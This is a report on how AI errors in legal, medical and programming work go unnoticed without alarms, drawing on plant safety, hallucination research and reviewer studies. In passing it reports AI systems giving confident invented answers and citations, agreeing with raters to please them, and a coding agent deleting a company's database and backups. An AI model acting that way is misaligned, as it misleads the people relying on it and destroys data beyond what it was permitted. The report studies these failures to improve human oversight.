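# Silent failure of AI assistance in knowledge work: what manual fallback is worth without an alarm

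## How alarms and manual takeover work in an automated plant

Manual fallback means that a person does a task without an automated system when the system's result is unusable. The practice comes from industry. Refineries, power stations and airliners run mostly under automatic control, and an alarm usually calls in a trained operator or pilot when conditions arise that the automation cannot handle. Lawyers, doctors and programmers now use AI systems to draft briefs, suggest diagnoses and write code, and the safeguard is again a qualified person who could do the work unaided. But a wrong brief or diagnosis usually looks like a right one. A silent failure is a wrong result with no sign that it is wrong, so the person has no cue to step in. Industrial plants show most clearly what such a cue does, because their engineers have had to specify every step between a fault and an operator taking manual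 control.

### A tank and its alarms

In an automated plant, a tank might supply liquid to the units downstream. Liquid enters through a valve and leaves at whatever rate those units draw it off. A sensor measures the level, and a controller, nowadays usually a small computer, compares it every second or so with a target the operator has entered, say eight metres. On an ordinary day, the controller works without anyone intervening, opening the inlet valve a little further when the level is too low and closing it a little when the level is too high.

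If the valve jams open, the level climbs past eight metres, the controller's signal to close has no effect, and the tank will overflow unless something else intervenes. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the British guidance that the Buncefield Standards Task Group drew up after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, describes the defences. It concerns tanks that staff fill from a pipeline or a ship, but the scheme fits the example. A high-level alarm is set somewhat above the normal level and uses the same gauge that staff use to run the tank. A "high-high" alarm with its own sensor is set higher, but still below the overfill level, beyond which the tank spills or suffers damage. The separate sensor matters because the controller and the high-level alarm both depend on the ordinary gauge. If that gauge sticks at eight metres, the controller has no error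 to correct and the high-level alarm stays quiet.

The distance between one level and the next has to equal the speed at which the liquid rises multiplied by the time people need to respond, and the task group wants sites to calculate it for the worst combination of the two. The tank that fills fastest may not need the largest gap. In an invented example, the level in one tank can rise by 5 centimetres a minute, and an operator needs 4 minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and close a valve by remote control, so the tank needs a gap of 20 centimetres. Another tank fills at only 2 centimetres a minute, but responding takes 20 minutes in all because somebody has to walk out to it and turn a wheel, so it needs a gap of 40 centimetres.

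The task group splits the response into detection, diagnosis and action. Detection means noticing that there is a problem. It is hardest when the problem develops slowly or the readings are ambiguous, and many other alarms can delay it. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that at BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, in 2022, seven minutes and 55 alarms passed between a high-level alarm on a drum and the operator's radio call about it. In diagnosis, the operator works out what is wrong and what to do, such as whether the level is truly high or the sensor has failed, and whether the valve has jammed or someone opened the wrong one. Action means reaching the right control, sometimes in protective clothing, operating it, and getting confirmation that it worked. The task group suggests walking through these steps with the operators to find the minimum time, then adding time for uncertainty and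 hesitation. Operators can hesitate because they worry that a shutdown might bring criticism later.

Takeover happens when a person stops relying on the automation and does the task. In the tank scheme, this point is fixed at the high-high alarm. After the earlier high alarm, an operator may still try the remotely operated valve. Once the high-high alarm sounds, staff must assume that the remote and automatic systems have failed, "even if they appear to be working", and somebody must go and shut a valve by hand. That valve may be seldom used and hard to reach, so this last gap may have to be the widest. Under this rule, the operator does not have to make the difficult judgement of whether the automation can still be trusted. Some tanks also have a trip, a device that closes the valves and stops the pumps automatically at the high-high level. Even then, an alarm should sound so that a person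 checks whether the trip worked.

The operator's next step after takeover depends on the process. For a storage tank, stopping the inflow ends the danger, although closing a valve too abruptly can send a damaging pressure surge up the pipeline. But shutting off the tank in the example would cut off supply to the units it feeds, so the operator may prefer to switch the controller to manual and set the valve by hand, keeping the level steady while someone repairs the fault.

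### What counts as an alarm

Engineers use "alarm" more narrowly than most people do. Under ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm standard, an alarm is an audible or visible signal to the operator of "an equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response", as worded in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted its standard from ISA-18.2. According to IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the primary function of an alarm system is to notify operators of abnormal conditions and support their response.

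Each phrase of the ISA definition excludes something, as the safety consultancy exida explains in *Alarm Management*. A limit that only triggers a log entry is not an alarm, because nobody sees or hears it. A message for a maintenance engineer is not an alarm either, because alarms are for the operator, and neither is a notice that a pump has stopped when stopping is normal. The last phrase requires a defined response that brings the process back to a desired state, and a condition that needs no prompt response should not be an alarm. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), similarly says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and that its limit should give operators enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse.

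Where a plant relies on an alarm to prevent a major accident, HSE counts the operator as part of the safety function. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, that function consists of the sensor, the device that displays or sounds the alarm, the operator's manual response, and the valve or pump on which the operator acts. A basic arrangement of this kind can count as cutting the risk by a factor of up to ten, but only if it has both an alarm and an operator who responds to it. To claim more, the site has to meet the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems.

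Outside process plants, it helps to distinguish alarms from other triggers. A trigger is anything that alerts a person to the need to take over, such as a customer's complaint, a failed test or the person's own doubt. An alarm is a trigger that arises automatically when a measured quantity leaves its permitted range or a check fails. Someone must be able to measure the quantity and set its limit in advance, which is easy for the level of a tank.

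### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of what this arrangement demands of people is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator, which designers had hoped to eliminate. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch (2017) linked the paper's timing to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Investigators attributed the accident partly to operator error, and managers, designers and regulators then called for removing operators from such systems altogether. Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge's paper by November 2016.

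Bainbridge argues that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for them. The two kinds of task left to the operator in an automated plant are monitoring whether the automatic system is working correctly and, if it is not, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

Laboratory studies of vigilance going back to 1950 had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic, audible alarms to detect rare abnormalities. Making the operator keep a written log, a traditional remedy, does not solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. It is less clear how far the half-hour limit applies outside control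 rooms, because it concerns a nearly static display, and a lawyer reading a draft sees new text in every line.

Bainbridge makes another argument about monitoring, which applies even when the operator stays alert. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more variables into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the purpose, it is hard to see what the operator could base that judgement on, which is why Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".

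Manual takeover also requires skill. An experienced operator can move a process from one level to another by hand quickly and smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner keeps overshooting. In the tank, the beginner opens the valve too far, then closes it too far, and the level swings. Physical skills like this deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one, and will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. Takeover tends to come when something is already wrong with the process and unusual actions are necessary, so it requires more than average skill.

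Diagnostic skill fades for a different reason. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves only by applying what they know and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Even a skilled person needs time to form a picture of the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this. Someone who takes over when an alarm sounds has not had that time and acts at first on minimal information.

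Her advice on what to do at that moment depends on the time available. Shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. If a process can safely run on for several minutes, the operator can work out what is happening in that time. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time by using manual responses that they practise thoroughly and often on a realistic simulator. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

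All this assumes that the alarm works. Operators who cannot keep watching a process in which nothing happens will not keep watching an alarm system that has worked for a long time either. Bainbridge asks who notices when the alarm fails, and accepts that an operator who must spot a rare event quickly may need "alarms on alarms". The fuel-storage guidance is more practical and calls for sites to test the whole chain, from the detector at the liquid surface to the closing valve, at intervals calculated from the failure record of the parts. Tests are needed because level switches can sit idle for long periods and develop what the task group calls "unrevealed faults", which are discovered only when the liquid rises and no alarm sounds. By a standard approximation in reliability engineering, if hidden faults arise at a rate λ per year and technicians test every *T* years, the device is out of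 action for about λ*T*/2 of the time. With one fault in twenty years and a yearly test, that is 2.5 per cent of the time. Technicians can run such a test because they know what a working alarm should do when the liquid reaches the switch.

The most awkward case in the paper is a fault that the automation itself hides. Suppose the tank springs a small leak. The level starts to drop, so the controller opens the inlet valve a little wider and the level returns to eight metres. As the leak grows, the valve keeps opening, and the level, which is the only variable with an alarm, stays normal. The level begins to fall only once the valve is fully open, and by then the controller can no longer correct it. Bainbridge writes that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way until the trend is beyond control. She proposes that the automation should also monitor unusual movements of the variables,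 which here would mean an alarm on the valve position or on the difference between inflow and outflow. Her general rule is that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Human performance tends to degrade gradually under strain, which engineers often list as an advantage of people over machines. Bainbridge thought computers should not copy this, because gradual decline makes failure harder to spot.

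To keep skills alive, she suggests a short spell of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that isn't possible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. She does not favour making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it. Frequent alarms at least give staff regular practice, so the most successful automation, which seldom requires manual intervention, may require the largest investment in training.

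### A signal and a person who can act on it

Bainbridge's paper reports no new experiment and draws on studies of process operators and pilots from a time when the computers they worked with followed fixed rules. The structure of its argument has held up better than some of its details. Human rescue requires both a signal that takeover is needed and a person who is able to take over, and a plant can have either without the other. If the high-level alarm sounds but the operator has forgotten how to steady the tank by hand, recovery is possible but unlikely. If both level sensors have stuck, no alarm sounds and the tank overflows, however skilled the operator in the control room is.

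Most discussion of fading skills concerns the person, but this report is about how much that person's ability to do the work by hand is worth when no alarm signals a failure.

Manual skill would be worth nothing against a silent failure if it came into play only after takeover, but it may also help someone notice the fault. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) restates Bainbridge's point that monitoring cannot be left to unskilled people, because they would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over. An operator who has often run the tank by hand might notice that the inlet valve is oddly far open for a quiet afternoon and go to look for a leak. The operator's doubt would also be a trigger, even though no sensor produced it. The value of manual fallback against silent failures depends heavily on how often competent people have such doubts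 and how often the doubts are right.

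## Why wrong AI output usually raises no alarm

A tank operator's doubt is a backup for the alarm. A lawyer reading an AI-written memo usually has only doubt, because nothing measures whether the memo is right. Adding a sensor would not be enough to create an alarm, because an alarm depends on several conditions that a tank meets but most professional work meets only in part.

### What an alarm needs

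An alarm needs a quantity that a device can measure independently of the controller, such as the level at a tank's separate high-high sensor. The quantity must have a known correct value or range, which engineers can work out from the tank's dimensions. They must also set a limit that leaves time to act.

This section compares three invented examples of knowledge work: a memo on whether a client may end a contract early, a diagnosis from a chest scan, and a function (a small, self-contained part of a program) that counts the working days between two dates.

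| | Tank level | Legal memo | Diagnosis | Function in a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | A second sensor, separate from the gauge | A legal database can confirm citations and quotations, but not the reasoning | A biopsy or a later scan, if the doctor orders one | Running the function shows at once what it does |
| Known correct value | Yes, from the tank's dimensions | None for the main conclusion until a court rules | Often only after weeks or months | Only for dates whose answer someone has worked out separately |
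| Limit | A height in metres | Clear for "does this case exist?", absent for "is this argument sound?" | Clear for a blood value, absent for the judgement that combines the findings | The output matches the expected answer or it does not |
| Time to act | Minutes, which engineers calculate | Usually days, until the memo goes out | Minutes to months, depending on the disease | Until the program goes into use |

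Time to respond is the alarm requirement that office work meets best, since a lawyer with three days before a deadline has far longer than an operator whose tank is filling. The requirement it meets least well is a known correct value to compare against. Many features of a memo are easy to measure, such as its length, its spelling or the number of cases it cites, but all of them can be normal when the conclusion is wrong. The function is the example most similar to the tank, because if someone has supplied the expected output, a computer can compare the actual output with it, and a failed test is a genuine alarm.

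### The oracle problem

Users of AI often lack what software testers call an oracle, which is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. The oracle problem is that for many programs no oracle exists, or using one is impractical. People often write a program because they do not know the answer. A tester can use a calendar to check a function that counts working days over one fortnight, but nobody will do this for every pair of dates over thirty years. An error that appears only when a public holiday falls on a Sunday may therefore survive the tests.

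Partial oracles, which are rules that every correct output must satisfy, help catch some errors. For a function that counts working days, the count can never exceed the total number of days, and the counts for January and February must add up to the count for the two months together. An output that breaks either rule is certainly wrong, but one that obeys both may still be wrong, for instance because the function ignores the same holiday in every calculation.

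Some legal and medical answers are also easier to check than others. A lawyer can easily confirm that a cited judgment exists by searching a database. But competent lawyers may disagree about whether a court would read a contract as a memo does, and the nearest thing to a definitive check, a ruling, comes after the client has acted. In medicine, a definitive check often exists but arrives late or requires an invasive test. The "impossible task" Bainbridge described, judging a control computer's decisions, was a version of the same problem.

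A professional can always check an AI system's output by redoing the work by hand and comparing the results. A mismatch shows that at least one result is wrong. But this may take as much time as the system saved, and it misses mistakes that the person and the system both make.

### Why wrong answers look like right ones

The way AI developers train their models makes bad answers less likely to look bad to a reader who has no oracle. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that assign probabilities to pieces of text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text which sentences people are likely to write. The sentences in that text are not labeled as true or false.

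Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining can be expected to produce plausible false statements, often called hallucinations, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof compares writing statements with the easier job of sorting them into valid and wrong. The test set is half true statements from the training distribution and half errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong statements. If this sorting goes wrong at a rate *m*, the share of wrong statements among those the model produces is at least

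2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the gap between the probability the model gives to everything above the threshold and the probability it should give it. The researchers argue that δ is small after pretraining.

The bound follows from the two possible sorting mistakes. An error passes as valid only if the model gives it a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so if many errors pass, the model is putting a lot of probability on errors. If many valid statements fall below the threshold, the model must also put a roughly corresponding amount of probability there. Valid statements below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest must be on errors.

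A person's birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. If the birthday never appears in the training text, there is no pattern to learn, and sorting right dates from wrong ones is no better than chance. Then *m* is near one half, and a model that names a date will nearly always be wrong. For facts that do appear, the theory predicts that if 20 per cent of birthdays occur exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, each in the requested day-and-month format.

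OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that mistakes in spelling and matching brackets disappear as models grow because these follow regular patterns, while rare and arbitrary facts stay unpredictable. The errors a reader would notice at a glance therefore disappear first.

Developers refine the model after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues accept that this works to some extent but argue that the usual tests work against it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance *p* of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when *p* − (1 − *p*) is above zero, that is, when the guess is more likely right than wrong.

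OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, got 24 per cent right and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent, got 22 per cent right and got 26 per cent wrong. The older model is far worse for someone relying on the answers, despite its slightly higher accuracy, because "I don't know" prompts the person to look elsewhere, while a confident wrong answer is a silent failure. Even so, 26 of every 48 answers the newer model gave were wrong. These figures come from one test and are weak evidence of error rates in ordinary use.

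Human preferences add to the problem. Developers often refine models with ratings from people. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of ignorance. Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). Readers are least likely to doubt an answer that fits what they already believe.

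The same work reports a mathematical argument that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Both claims can be true, since a model that can decline does not have to answer every question correctly. But it has to decline when its answer would be wrong, and its confidence only partly indicates when that is.

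Tidy presentation used to be weak evidence of careful work. Suppose a law firm's juniors write 100 memos, 10 of which contain a serious legal error, and that 6 of those 10 are untidy, compared with 9 of the 90 sound ones. An untidy memo then has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong (6 in 15), and a tidy one about 5 per cent (4 in 85). If an AI system writes all 100 memos with the same number of legal errors but no untidiness, each tidy memo has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. A partner who is still reassured by tidiness is then relying on something that no longer helps distinguish sound memos from wrong ones.

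Length makes this worse. *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen's two-part essay on Bainbridge's paper, describes a developer supervising AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The agents first submit a plan for approval. The plan is often more than 50 or 100 lines long and is written with complete conviction. Most plans are fine, but now and then one contains an absurd inference deep in the text, and the developer approves it. Friedrichsen says this is probably the worst possible interface for catching rare errors. The essay offers no measurements, but its description fits what the theory predicts about form.

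Omissions are hard to notice because the text may contain no wrong sentence. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 written radiology scenarios. Each described a lung nodule and an emergency, such as trapped air collapsing a lung. When the instruction asked for all significant findings, the models reported the emergency almost every time. When it asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, two of them mentioned the emergency in fewer than one scenario in ten, and the other two in about half. In the remaining cases, a doctor would have received a competent text about the nodule that left out the emergency. These rates may not carry over to current clinical systems, because Shin generated the scenarios from templates and used language models as judges, and one leading model in the wider study reliably kept reporting the dangers.

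### How often users let a failure pass

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count the AI failures that users didn't remark on. They took 100,000 English-language conversations, dated April 2023 to May 2024, from WildChat, a public collection of anonymised chats from people who let researchers publish them in return for free access to ChatGPT. A much newer AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, tagged each conversation as a success or a failure. A failure counted as visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the answer, complaining or repeating the request, and as invisible if the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong.

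The model tagged 62,557 conversations as failures, of which 79 per cent were invisible, 12 per cent visible and 9 per cent a mixture. A company that watches only for complaints would miss most of these failures. In the most common pattern, which the researchers call the walkaway, the user stops writing with the problem unsolved. In another common pattern, the confidence trap, the system presents a wrong answer as certain and the user accepts it. In a third, the silent mismatch, the system competently answers a question the user did not ask.

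A user may notice a failure that is classed as invisible. In a walkaway, for example, the user might spot an invented fact, close the window and look it up elsewhere. The conversation would still count as an invisible failure, because the record ends with the last message. In 63 per cent of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had almost no opportunity to react. Among longer conversations, the invisible share falls to 50 per cent. That is probably the fairer figure for users who could have objected, although people may also keep writing because an answer was bad, which would make failures look more visible than they are.

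The tags are also uncertain. Potts and Sudhof had both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tag a sample of 10,000 conversations, and the two models agreed on failure tags 94 per cent of the time. Both models worked from the same short report on each conversation, which AI models had compiled and which listed signals such as "user corrects AI". When they read the conversations directly, agreement fell to 86 per cent. Two models can also agree and both be wrong, and an error that the tagging model could not recognise counts as a success. The count therefore leaves out some of the most silent failures, though it includes some that users noticed.

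The researchers also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 itself. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent with the original answers to under 10 per cent. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but the design made this almost inevitable, since no user was there to read the new answers. The fall in failures is more informative, because it means a reviewer now has fewer errors to catch and has to read more good answers to find each one.

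Visible failure was most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to expert users and to work that is easy to verify, as one would expect from the oracle problem.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied AI failures with public consequences in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They selected 695 cases from two public databases of AI incidents in which something went wrong between a deployed system and the people using or encountering it, and sorted them into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. In 152 cases, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 114 of those, a person was involved at every contribution the system made, so having someone present was not enough to catch the error in time.

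In one case, the consultancy Deloitte used GPT-4o to help write an A$440,000 report for an Australian government department. The report contained invented academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Anyone could easily have looked up the references, but the errors reached the published report, where an academic outside the firm found them. In a very different case, more than 170 apps made with the app builder Lovable went out with a faulty login check.

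The 152 cases make up 22 per cent of the collection, but that share does not measure how often AI errors go undetected. An incident enters a public database only after somebody discovers it, so undiscovered errors are missing. Errors that staff caught in time to prevent harm rarely appear either, and nobody knows how many correct results the same systems produced. Wang and colleagues warn against reading their counts as rates. They also checked 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection.

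### Plants and ships also fail silently

One of Britain's worst industrial accidents began with the fault imagined earlier for the tank, a gauge stuck at an acceptable reading. On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot was filling with petrol. *Buncefield*, the official report by the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, describes a gauge that staff used to follow the filling and an independent switch that should have stopped it if the level rose too high.

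According to the investigators' timeline in Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006), the gauge showed an unchanging level from about 3 a.m., although fuel was still entering the tank at 550 cubic metres an hour. The tank should have been full by 5.20. The switch was not working either, and there was "no means to alert the control room staff", according to the official summary reproduced by Brazier (2011) in *Buncefield why did it happen*. Pumping continued for 40 minutes after the tank began to overflow, according to Automation World's *UK fire probe could have broad impact*, and the petrol formed a vapour cloud that exploded.

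The gauge had already stuck repeatedly since a service in August 2005, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011). Howard's *The Buncefield Incident* (2013) adds that it was working when the engineer left after a repair visit, but kept sticking after each one. On the night itself, nearly 1,300 cubic metres of petrol flowed into the tank between 3.00 and 5.20 a.m. while the gauge showed no change. A simple comparison of inflow and level, of the kind Bainbridge had proposed, would have exposed the fault more than two hours before the overflow.

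The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket on 10 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to an NTSB letter (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come apart about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates and no longer corrected for wind, current or sea.

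The ship did have an alarm for this sort of error. The autopilot compared positions and had a limit of 200 metres, according to an earlier letter from the NTSB (1995). But with the cable broken, the receiver was supplying dead-reckoned positions, so the comparison included no independent measurement of the ship's position. It therefore could not detect the drift, which grew to more than a hundred times the limit. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the mark.

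In both accidents, the alarms failed because part of the chain was broken or not independent. A correct value existed all along, and investigators could say afterwards exactly which check would have found the fault. The Buncefield Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* called for high-integrity systems to keep fuel in its tanks. Nobody can make an equally definite recommendation for a memo that misjudges what a court will decide.

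### How far the comparison with plants holds

Writers who apply Bainbridge to office work mostly stress its similarities to industrial automation. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, argue that AI tools turn people from producers into evaluators, just as automation turned operators into monitors. They focus particularly on lost feedback. When paper mills moved operators from the machines into control rooms, the operators lost the smells and sounds that had helped them diagnose faults. Programmers using the coding assistant Copilot similarly missed the discussions and competing answers they would have found on a web forum, and one said errors were harder to see in code they had not written.

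This matters for silent failures because such details often prompt doubt. The evidence comes mainly from small user studies of early tools, and the loss is only partial because writing instructions for an AI system is still a form of production, as Simkute and colleagues note.

Friedrichsen says the main difference between plant operators and office workers is time, since an operator may have only seconds to react and an office worker usually has much longer. He thinks the difference is smaller than it looks, because companies expect people to check AI output faster than they could have produced it, often under stress. With agents, the difference can disappear. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. Friedrichsen adds that people must direct agents as well as watch them, a task Bainbridge's operators did not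 have. Wang and colleagues also point out that the older research concerned trained operators of machines with fixed functions. Anyone can now give an AI system an open-ended task in ordinary language.

Test results are also a poor guide to a language model's later answers. A level switch that passes its yearly test will probably work next week, but a model may give different answers to the same question, and a right answer about one contract is weak evidence that it will be right about the next.

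The two settings differ most in what can be inferred from silence. The level alarm in the earlier example, which is tested yearly, is out of action 2.5 per cent of the time. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the level is too high and no alarm sounds, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,000. If a memo has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a serious error and there is no check on its conclusion, the chance remains 1 in 100 however long the silence lasts.

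An alarm could be built for errors in citations, quotations, arithmetic and code with known expected outputs, because a correct value exists to check against. This isn't possible for a legal judgement, or for a diagnosis before the disease shows clear signs, because there is nothing yet to compare the answer with. Most professional documents contain both kinds of content. If a citation check raises no alarm, that is evidence only about the citations, and noticing an error in the conclusion still depends on the reader doubting it.

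## Whether reviewers notice errors when nothing prompts them

Without an alarm, reviewers have to detect errors themselves, and researchers can score reviewers and alarms in the same way. The detection rate is the share of wrong results that the reviewer or alarm flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct results flagged. The false alarm rate matters because a lawyer who doubted every memo would catch every error but would have to redo all the work. Measuring either rate requires knowing which results are wrong, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted errors or used questions with known answers.

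### Attention goes to other work

People who review AI output have difficulty because reviewing competes with their other work. They seldom face a nearly static display, the kind to which Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. The participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks by hand, while a computer watched four gauges for a pointer that drifted off centre. When the computer detected a drift, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The missed drifts were silent failures, although the pointer was in plain view. The researchers told participants to concentrate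 on the two manual tasks, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

Participants worked through 12 ten-minute blocks, each containing 16 drifts. For one group, the computer's reliability was constant: it caught 14 drifts in every block for some participants and 9 for others. For the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9. Both groups had detected drifts well when practising by hand. Participants with the alternating computer were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the drifts it missed, but the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. When the computer stopped detecting anything in the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

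When the computer's reliability stayed constant, whether it was high or low made no significant difference. A computer that caught only 9 drifts every ten minutes left 7 for the participant to find, so people did not miss drifts because they were rare. The researchers suggest that people form an early view of how a machine behaves and keep it as long as the behaviour stays the same. The problem also depended on having other tasks, since Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people who only had to monitor detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was.

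A doctor who checks AI-written notes between patients is more like the busy participants. A language model's reliability varies a good deal from one request to the next. On this evidence, that variation might keep users alert, but only if they find out which answers were wrong. If the failures are silent, the model's reliability will seem constant to them.

Having an automated aid can leave people worse at noticing problems than having none. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid responded at a much lower rate than those who had only the flight instruments. The research report *Automation* describes a comparison of people handling the same events with and without an aid, and attributes the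 missed events to the aid itself rather than to general complacency. When the aid worked properly, people who had it did modestly better than those without it.

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for two tendencies: following automated advice when other available information contradicts it, and missing a problem because the automation did not report it.

### Rare errors are harder to find

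As AI systems improve, each reviewer has fewer errors to find, and people miss rare things more often than common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Mitroff, one of the researchers, compares this with breast screening, where up to 1 in 100 examinations shows cancer but any particular sign of cancer may be ten times rarer. Particular AI errors, such as an invented allergy, the wrong knee or a missing warning in a clinical note, are likewise much rarer than errors as a whole.

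When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms. The usual interpretation, according to *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), is that searchers demand stronger evidence before reporting a target and give up sooner when they have not found one.

Giving up sooner when errors are rare is partly sensible. Suppose a second careful reading of a note takes two minutes and finds half of the remaining errors. If one note in five still contains an error, a doctor finds one error for every 20 minutes of extra reading. If one note in a hundred does, finding an error takes 400 minutes, so a busy doctor will reasonably spend the time on something else, and the remaining errors will go out unnoticed.

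*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people adapted to rare targets by responding faster, and that many of their misses were hasty responses they corrected when given the chance. A pause before signing might therefore help reviewers catch some errors. It would help less when an error is hard to recognize. A wrong sentence in a note may look just like a correct one, whereas someone searching luggage knows what a knife looks like.

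### A displayed answer changes the reviewer's own judgement

Radiologists can read mammograms without help, so they should find an AI's suggestions easy to check. The best-known test of this is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez (2026) examines in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the researchers had prepared but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

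| Radiologists | Graded correctly, right suggestion | Graded correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to how well radiologists read mammograms when the AI's suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists scored more than twice as high as inexperienced ones. This is some of the best evidence that manual skill protects against silent failures before anyone has decided to take over from the AI. But even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

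The table does not show how the radiologists would have graded the same 12 mammograms without a suggestion, and some of those errors might have happened anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured such a baseline. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients with hard-to-diagnose conditions. An AI assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation but showed them to the doctor in only a random selection. When its leading suggestions were wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with them in 55.8 per cent of the consultations where the doctor could see them and 38.8 per cent of those where the doctor could not.

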